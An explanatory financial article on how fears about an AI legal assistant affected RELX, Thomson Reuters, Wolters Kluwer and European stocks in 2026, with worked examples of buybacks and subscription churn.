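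Brokers' recommendations deserve some caution too. Reuters' *Money managers' AI-driven selloff overdone, says Morgan Stanley* describes a pattern in the early weeks of 2026 in which an AI product appeared, shares fell, and brokers' analysts then argued that the fall was overdone. Banks often want business from the companies they assess, as Morgan Stanley discloses in its own research.

### How a share buyback works

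Nils Pratley, a financial columnist at the *Guardian*, advised RELX to keep buying back its own shares. In a buyback, a company uses cash to buy its own shares on the stock market. It then cancels the shares or holds them, with no claim on its profits. The remaining shareholders own a larger part of a company that has less cash.

RELX buys back its shares in small steps. On 25 February it bought 300,000, about one in every 6,000 of its shares, according to RELX's *Transaction in Own Shares* (2026). It spent £1.5 billion on buybacks in 2025 and planned to spend £2.25 billion in 2026. Dorset put the 2026 amount at roughly 6% of RELX's market value. Bank of America's figure of about 10% probably includes dividends.

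Whether the remaining shareholders gain depends on the price the company pays. Suppose a company with 100 million shares spends £200 million of spare cash on a buyback. In the first three rows of the table, the company, including that cash, is really worth £2 billion, or £20 a share. In the last row, AI has damaged the business, and the company is worth only £800 million.

| True value of a share | Price the company pays | Shares it buys | True value of each remaining share |
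|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £10 | 20 million | £22.50 |
| £20 | £20 | 10 million | £20.00 |
| £20 | £25 | 8 million | £19.57 |
| £8 | £10 | 20 million | £7.50 |

In the first row, shareholders who sell at £10 give up something worth £20, and those who stay share the difference. In the last two rows, the company overpays, so the sellers gain at the expense of those who stay. If the company's profit is unchanged, earnings per share rise in all four cases because there are fewer shares, so a rise doesn't prove that a buyback was a good use of money.

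Pratley's advice made sense if the first row described RELX. At the August 2025 price of £37, £2.25 billion would have bought about 61 million shares. At around £20.50, it would buy about 110 million. But RELX spent £1.5 billion on buybacks in 2025, mostly at much higher prices, so its record does not show that its managers can tell when the shares are cheap. If the pessimists were right about AI, the last row would describe RELX, and it would do better to pay the cash out as dividends or spend it on new products.

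LSEG also announced a £3 billion buyback, up from £2.1 billion in 2025, according to interactive investor's *London Stock Exchange bounces on share buyback boost*. Experian had begun a $1 billion buyback in January. Troy supported all three buybacks.

### Could Europe gain without building AI?

The second argument was about the whole European market. Siddhi Purohit, a fund manager at RBC BlueBay, called Europe "an unexpected refuge from AI displacement concerns" in Morningstar's *Could European Stocks Be the Home of the Anti-AI Trade?*. By Purohit's count, businesses built on physical assets, such as power grids and mines, made up about 38% of the European market and 18% of the American one. Service businesses made up 47% of the European market and 67% of the American one.

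These investors wanted companies that Josh Brown, an American wealth manager, called HALO stocks, for "heavy asset, low obsolescence". Goldman Sachs reported in February that its group of such European companies had beaten a group with few physical assets by 35% since the start of 2025. Most of that period came before the legal plugin, and government spending on defence and infrastructure had helped the asset-heavy companies.

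European shares were also cheaper than American ones relative to earnings. European Business Magazine's *Why Investors Are Pouring Record Sums Into European Stocks* (2026) gave a price-to-earnings ratio of 18.3 for the Stoxx Europe 600, an index of large European companies, and 27.7 for the S&P 500. Much of the gap reflects the many technology companies in the American index. The European ratio had been lower for about 70% of the previous 25 years, so European shares were not cheap compared with their own past.

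European share funds took in about $10 billion a week for two consecutive weeks, and February was heading for a record. According to Semafor's *Investors pivot to European stocks amid US uncertainty* (2026), the reasons included fear of an AI bubble and a better outlook for Europe's economy. S&P Global (2026) found that investors in exchange-traded funds put money into broad European funds in February while taking it out of funds that hold European financial companies.

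Some investors also hoped that European companies would gain by using AI that others had paid to build. Fidelity's *Europe will be central to the next wave of AI winners* pointed to the region's banks, insurers, drug companies and industrial firms. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected 43% of the European companies they followed to benefit from adopting AI, compared with 49% in North America. They expected lower costs to matter more than higher sales for 80% of European companies. They also thought 37% would reduce their workforce, about double the share in other regions, so shareholders' gains could come partly from job cuts.

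This hope has two weaknesses. An insurer's competitors can buy the same tools, so competition may force it to pass most of the savings to customers. European firms had also been slow to adopt AI. In October 2025 *Is Europe being left behind in the AI boom?* reported that 13.5% of them used AI in 2024, while estimates for American firms ranged from 20% to 40%. The consultancy Capital Economics expected Europe's gains to be "smaller and slower". Investors viewed the idea more favourably later in the year, when a group of European AI adopters chosen by Bank of America did better than the big American cloud companies, according to Fortune (2026).

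### What Europe had to lose

Europe has few large technology companies, and many of them were the kind that investors were selling. RELX, Wolters Kluwer, LSEG, Experian and the German software company SAP had given European investors a way to own fast-growing digital businesses at home. Most of the European technology companies that Morningstar covers sell software, according to its *Software Stocks*. American investors who lost money on software could also own Nvidia or Alphabet, but Europe had few equivalents beyond ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

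Several of these companies had bad news of their own. In January, SAP had its largest one-day fall since 2020 after forecasting slightly slower growth in contracted cloud sales, according to Morningstar's *European Software Stocks*. The French software company Dassault Systèmes had its worst day ever on 11 February, and the Dutch payments company Adyen fell 20% the next day, both after publishing disappointing forecasts.

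In euros, though, gains elsewhere in the market exceeded these losses. AlphaValue's *A Jolly Nasty Mess Is Unfolding* listed 29 European companies whose shares investors had sold because of AI. By 4 February these companies were worth €630 billion and had fallen 14% since the start of the year, a loss of very roughly €100 billion. European banks, worth €2,200 billion, had risen 7%, a gain of over €140 billion. Someone who owned the whole market came out ahead, but Train did not, because almost half his trust was in four of the fallen companies.

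By the end of February the Stoxx Europe 600 was up about 7% for the year, according to Allianz Global Investors' *European Equities Outlook Q1 2026* (2026). Mining and other basic resources had gained 18%, while media, the sector most obviously at risk from AI, had lost 11%.

Some strategists thought investors were buying Europe for the wrong reason. In *European stocks called ‘value traps’ as AI fears rattle US markets* (Khan, 2026), Daniel Gerard of State Street, an American financial company, called Europe a "value trap", meaning shares that look cheap but stay cheap because the businesses are weak. He thought European growth and earnings were both poor. Earnings per share had risen only about 4% in the last quarter of 2025, by Allianz's figures. Matthew Carter of UBS saw Europe's lack of technology as a drawback. In *How should EMEA investors approach AI and technology?*, Carter (2026)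 advised Europeans to look beyond their home markets, because an investor who owns few AI companies will miss much of the gain if AI succeeds.

The part of the market that investors considered safe from AI was also shrinking. In mid-January, investors thought AI threatened companies that made up about 4% of the MSCI Europe index, according to the Morgan Stanley report that Deep News summarised. By 13 February the figure was 24%, and banks accounted for more than half of it. Investors feared that if AI put many people out of work, some would stop repaying their loans, and owning physical branches would not protect banks from those losses.

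## How have the companies done since?

All three legal publishers have kept growing since February, at about the same pace as before. RELX shares had recovered all of their 3 February loss by early June, and at the start of December they cost about 20% more than on the day before the fall. The publishers have clearly not lost customers suddenly. These results are much weaker evidence against the slow decline that many investors feared, because most of the publishers' revenue comes from subscriptions, which customers usually cancel only at renewal.

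The legal publishers' results are the best test of the fears about the plugin, because most of the other companies whose shares fell, including Experian and Pearson, sell little or nothing to lawyers.

### Sales since February

Companies usually report organic growth, which leaves out the effects of currency movements and of buying and selling businesses. RELX calls a similar measure underlying growth. The latest figures in the table come from Thomson Reuters (2026), Wolters Kluwer (2026) and Koopman's *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (2026).

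| Company | Latest period | Growth, whole company | Growth, legal division | Legal growth before the plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | July to September 2026 | 10% | 9% | 9% (July to September 2025) |
| RELX | January to September 2026 | 7% | 10% | 9% (2025) |
| Wolters Kluwer | January to September 2026 | 6% | – | – |

Growth in Thomson Reuters' legal division was rising before the plugin's release, from 7% in 2024 to 8% in the first half of 2025 and 9% in the third quarter (Thomson Reuters, 2025). A year later, it was still 9%.

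Thomson Reuters' Corporates division is in some ways a better test, because its customers include the in-house legal departments that Anthropic built the plugin for. Its organic growth rose from 7% to 10% over the same year. But the division also sells tax and risk software, and the company does not report the legal part separately.

The company's revenue grew 10% overall, but its subscriptions grew more slowly. Recurring revenue grew 8%, down from 9% a year earlier, while revenue from one-off transactions grew 23%, up from 4%. If transactions had grown by 4% again, total growth would have been about 7.5%. The news division grew an unusually high 12%, which trend's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026) attributed to higher fees from licensing news for AI training. Those fees don't show whether lawyers will keep paying for Westlaw.

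The same article reported that Thomson Reuters had raised its growth forecast for 2026 from about 8% to between 8.5% and 9%. The increase came mostly from leaving out the print business, where revenue was shrinking. The company sold 51% of that business to the investment firm KKR on 1 October. The forecast for the three largest divisions, including the legal one, did not change.

Wolters Kluwer grew 6% in the first nine months, the same as in 2025, and kept its forecast for the year. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reported slightly weaker growth of 5% in the first quarter, with recurring revenue up 7% and other revenue down 5%. Falling print sales reduced the group's growth that quarter by 1.3 percentage points. But group growth is a poor measure of how the legal business is doing, because that business brings in only about a sixth of revenue. If its growth fell from 6% to zero, group growth would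 fall by only about one percentage point.

RELX's businesses outside law matter more, because investors had marked down the whole company. In the first half of 2026 the risk division grew 8%, its average for the past decade, and the scientific and medical division grew 6%, faster than in 2025. More than 90% of the risk division's revenue comes from customers' computers requesting data directly, according to RELX's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026), a transcript of the company's call with analysts on 23 July. An AI assistant that replaces the software bankers use on screen therefore poses little threat to most of the division's revenue.

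RELX's scientific journals have also done roughly what their defenders predicted in February. Researchers submitted over 20% more articles than a year before, and RELX published 7% more. Erik Engstrom, the chief executive, said Claude for Science, Anthropic's software for scientists, was good for the industry and did not compete with RELX. The division's most pressing risk may be an American proposal to stop researchers from using federal grants to pay for journal subscriptions and publication fees. When Will Packer, an analyst at BNP Paribas, asked about the proposal, Nick Luff, the finance chief, said he thought RELX could adapt by offering researchers a choice of journals.

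RELX's underlying growth figure excludes currency movements, the decline in print and the timing of trade exhibitions. Total revenue grew 5% at constant exchange rates in the first half, but only 3% in pounds.

### What the 90% figure measures

Karpmyr (2026), in *Lexisnexis*, reported in July that AI products made up 90% of LexisNexis's new sales. The figure comes from the July call, when Engstrom told an analyst that Lexis+ with Protégé accounted for about 90% of the value of new legal sales and roughly three quarters of the value of renewals.

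That package includes both the library and the assistant, so the 90% does not show how much of the price new customers pay is for the AI. A company that promotes one package above all others will also sell mostly that package. As Engstrom pointed out, new sales are a small part of RELX's revenue. About 85% of legal revenue comes from subscriptions.

The figure for renewals is more informative, but it is a share of the contracts that customers renewed, so it doesn't show how many customers left. Sceptics expected customers to keep the library, drop the publisher's assistant and use Claude instead. The figure suggests that few have done so, though some of those who kept the assistant may have had little choice if LexisNexis offered them no attractive price for the library alone.

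### Share prices

RELX and Thomson Reuters shares both rose above their prices from before the fall.

| | RELX | Thomson Reuters (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Close, 2 February | £25.85 | $109.03 |
| Close, 3 February | £22.14 | about $91.80 |
| Lowest price by early June | £19.91 | – |
| Latest price | £30.95 (2 December) | $118.78 (4 November) |
| Change since 2 February | +20% | +9% |
| Change since 3 February | +40% | +29% |

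*The latest RELX price is the average the company paid for its own shares that day. The latest Thomson Reuters price is from early afternoon trading.*

RELX shares kept falling after the first week of February. UBS recorded a price of £20.52 on 12 February, and a Google price summary shows a low of £19.91 and a recovery to £26.09 by early June. In early November RELX bought its own shares at daily averages of £29.53 to £30.93. On 3 February 2025 it had paid an average of £40.03 (RELX, 2025), so someone who bought shares then and still held them in November was down 23%, before dividends.

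Wolters Kluwer shares were recovering too. Drimble's *Wolters Kluwer legt solide kwartaalrapport voor* (2026) reported that they rose further after the November results reassured investors.

Thomson Reuters shares fell 8.3% during trading on 3 November, to about $112, according to Wallace's *Thomson Reuters (NASDAQ:TRI) Shares Down 8.3% After Earnings Miss* (2026). Adjusted earnings were $0.81 a share, up 14% from a year before but below analysts' forecasts, according to Baystreet.ca's *Thomson Reuters’ Financial Results Miss Wall Street Targets*. The miss was small, but the fall was about half as large, in percentage terms, as the one the plugin caused. The shares rose 6.4% the next day, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Thomson Reuters Surges 6.4% in a Single Session to $118.78* (2026) found no clear reason for the rise.

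Some headlines that day also made the results look worse than they were. BNN Bloomberg's *Thomson Reuters reports Q3 profit down from year ago* (2026) gave net profit as $339 million, down from $423 million. Most of the drop was because the 2025 figure included a one-off gain from the sale of Thomson Reuters' remaining stake in Elite, a software business.

A share consolidation slightly complicates the comparison of Thomson Reuters' share prices. In a consolidation, a company replaces its shares with a smaller number, so each one represents a larger part of the business. In May, Thomson Reuters paid its shareholders $605 million and cut the number of shares by about 6.5 million, or 1.5% (Thomson Reuters, 2026). A person who held 100 shares in February would have received about $136 and been left with 98.5 shares. The original 100 shares were worth $10,903 on 2 February, and the remaining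 shares plus the cash were worth about $11,840 on 4 November. The gain of 8.6% is almost the same as the 9% in the table. RELX did not consolidate its shares in this period.

### RELX's buyback and the price of its profits

RELX kept buying its own shares, as Nils Pratley had advised in February. It bought 373,957 on the day of the fall, at an average of £23.36 according to RELX, and another 431,217 the next day. EconoTimes' *RELX Completes 2026 Buyback After Repurchasing 87.9 Million Shares* (2026) put the full-year cost at £2.25 billion, an average of about £25.60 a share.

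The shares RELX bought back would have cost £2.72 billion at the price of 2 December. If that price is fair, the remaining shareholders are better off by about £470 million, or 27p a share. Buying early helped, because RELX had spent £1.75 billion of the money by the end of June, when the shares were cheaper. But it also borrowed more, and its net debt rose from £7.2 billion to £8.7 billion in six months.

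The buyback makes some of RELX's figures look stronger than the business. Net profit rose 7% in the first half at constant exchange rates, while adjusted earnings per share rose faster, by 11%, mostly because there were fewer shares. The company's market value has risen less than its share price for the same reason. It rose 15%, from about £46.9 billion on 2 February to £53.8 billion on 2 December.

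RELX shares rose 51% between 12 February and 2 December, mostly because investors became less worried about what the company would earn in later years. Higher profits explain only a small part of the recovery, as adjusted earnings per share grew 8% in pounds in the first half. If investors still expect the same earnings for 2026 as they did on 12 February, the share price has risen from 14 times those earnings to about 21 times.

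The people who called RELX cheap in February have therefore been right so far. The shares have just passed Deutsche Bank's February target, the lowest of the three banks', but are still well below the other two. The sellers may still have acted sensibly, by avoiding a real risk that has not yet come true.

### Why lost customers would take time to show

Legal subscriptions often run for several years. A law firm that signed a three-year contract in late 2025 cannot leave until late 2028, even if it prefers Claude. If a publisher's contracts all last three years and their end dates are spread evenly, only a third of its customers can leave in any one year. If 10% of those customers left, revenue would be only 3.3% lower by the end of the year. The loss in that year's accounts would be about half as large, because the departures would be spread over the year.

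Charging more for AI features can hide even a serious loss of customers for a while. In the example below, a publisher loses 15% of its customers at each renewal, but at the first renewal it persuades the rest to pay 20% more to get an AI assistant.

| | Customers | Price each | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first renewal | 100 | £10,000 | £1,000,000 |
| After the first renewal, with the AI upgrade | 85 | £12,000 | £1,020,000 |
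| After the second renewal, with no new upgrade | 72 | £12,000 | £864,000 |

After the first renewal, the publisher could truthfully report growing sales and strong demand for AI. The loss would not appear in its accounts until the second renewal, up to three years later.

Nothing suggests that RELX is losing customers at this rate. Engstrom said the number of institutions using Lexis+ with Protégé was still growing, probably slightly faster than before. But part of RELX's growth comes from moving customers onto the AI package, and about three quarters of renewals are already on it, so fewer customers are left to move.

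Adam Berlin, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, pressed Engstrom on what else customers would pay for once they had upgraded. Engstrom compared the upgrade to the move from printed books to electronic databases, which had let RELX sell more advanced products for years afterwards. Luff gave the example of Lex Machina, a service LexisNexis had recently built into the package that uses past cases to estimate how long a lawsuit might take. Neither gave a figure for the extra revenue.

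RELX's forecasts would not reveal a slowdown early either. The company expects "strong" growth in its legal division this year, but Luff said it uses that word for growth of 6% or more, so growth could fall from 10% to 6% without the wording changing.

Even complete and accurate figures for 2026 could not settle what investors disagreed about in February. A drop of about one percentage point in expected long-run growth was enough to explain the fall in RELX shares. A difference that small would be very hard to find in nine months of results, because a single large contract or a good year for exhibitions could hide it.

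### Where trouble would show first

Some figures would show a problem sooner than total sales, though the publishers disclose only some of them.

| Figure | Early sign of trouble | Latest disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal rate | Fewer customers renew, or they renew for less | RELX calls legal renewals strong but gives no rate |
| New sales | The publisher signs fewer new customers | RELX calls them strong but gives no total |
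| Growth in recurring revenue | Subscriptions grow more slowly | Thomson Reuters 8%, down from 9%; Wolters Kluwer 7% in the first quarter, the same as in 2025 |
| Income per user | Customers pay less for each person who uses the product | At RELX, users are growing faster than revenue |
| Profit margin | AI costs rise faster than sales | RELX up 0.7 percentage points; Thomson Reuters down 0.3 |

The renewal rate would be the most useful of these, because it measures customers' decisions as they make them. Hargreaves Lansdown took RELX's strong renewals and new business as a sign that customers were adopting its AI tools instead of turning to newer competitors. That is a reasonable reading, but a law firm might renew LexisNexis, buy Harvey as well, and decide in a few years that it needs only one.

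The least encouraging figure for RELX is income per user, which appears to be falling. Engstrom mentioned, as good news, that the number of people using Lexis+ with Protégé was growing faster than its value, which appears to mean revenue. For example, if a firm with 100 users pays £200,000 a year, then adds 20 users and pays 10% more, RELX earns an extra £20,000 but its income per user falls from £2,000 to £1,833. This may be harmless, since the new users could be people who had no access before and cost RELX little to serve. They may also make the firm less likely to cancel. It would be more worrying if large customers were getting more access for their money by threatening to switch.

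Heavier use also now costs RELX more, because it pays for AI models each time someone asks a question. LexisNexis charges a fixed subscription, so it cannot automatically pass that cost on. Luff said the cost of models was rising but was still less than 1% of RELX's total costs. That is less than about £31 million for the first half of the year. Even if the legal division had spent all of it, that would be only about 3% of the division's £959 million revenue. The division's profit grew 13%, faster than its sales, so AI costs have not yet kept its profit margin from rising.

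The evidence on costs is less clear at Thomson Reuters. Its adjusted margin slipped from 35.8% to 35.5%, but that measure excludes amortisation, the yearly charge for software the company has already built. That charge rose, so the margin doesn't reflect all of the company's spending on new products. Free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell 23%, but mostly because of taxes and the timing of payments, so the drop is weak evidence of rising AI costs.

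Wolters Kluwer also plans to raise spending on product development to between 12% and 13% of revenue, with more of it in the second half of the year, according to Quartr's *Wolters Kluwer (WKL) H1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). On 2025 sales, that would be about €735 million to €800 million. The increase could reflect confidence or pressure from competitors, and only later sales will show which.

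One-off payments can also raise a division's profit margin for a year without any improvement in its business. Christophe Cherblanc, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated on the July call that a settlement Anthropic had made with publishers could be worth almost 1% of the scientific division's revenue. Luff would not discuss it, but said RELX records money from any legal settlement as a reduction in costs.

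None of these figures would show growth that the publishers missed. Packer said Harvey and Legora had reported combined annual revenue of more than $400 million. RELX's legal division is growing at 10%, which adds roughly $240 million in revenue a year. When asked how LexisNexis's own workflow products compared, Engstrom described the size of the markets but gave no revenue figure. He put legal information in the United States at about $5 billion a year and legal software at about $25 billion, which many people expect to reach $75 billion to $100 billion within ten years.

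Engstrom said RELX would not lead that larger market and did not plan to compete directly with software companies there. LexisNexis could therefore keep all its customers and still miss most of the growth in lawyers' spending on technology. Investors seem to have partly accepted this, because even after the recovery they pay about a third less for each pound of RELX's expected earnings than they did at the 2025 peak.
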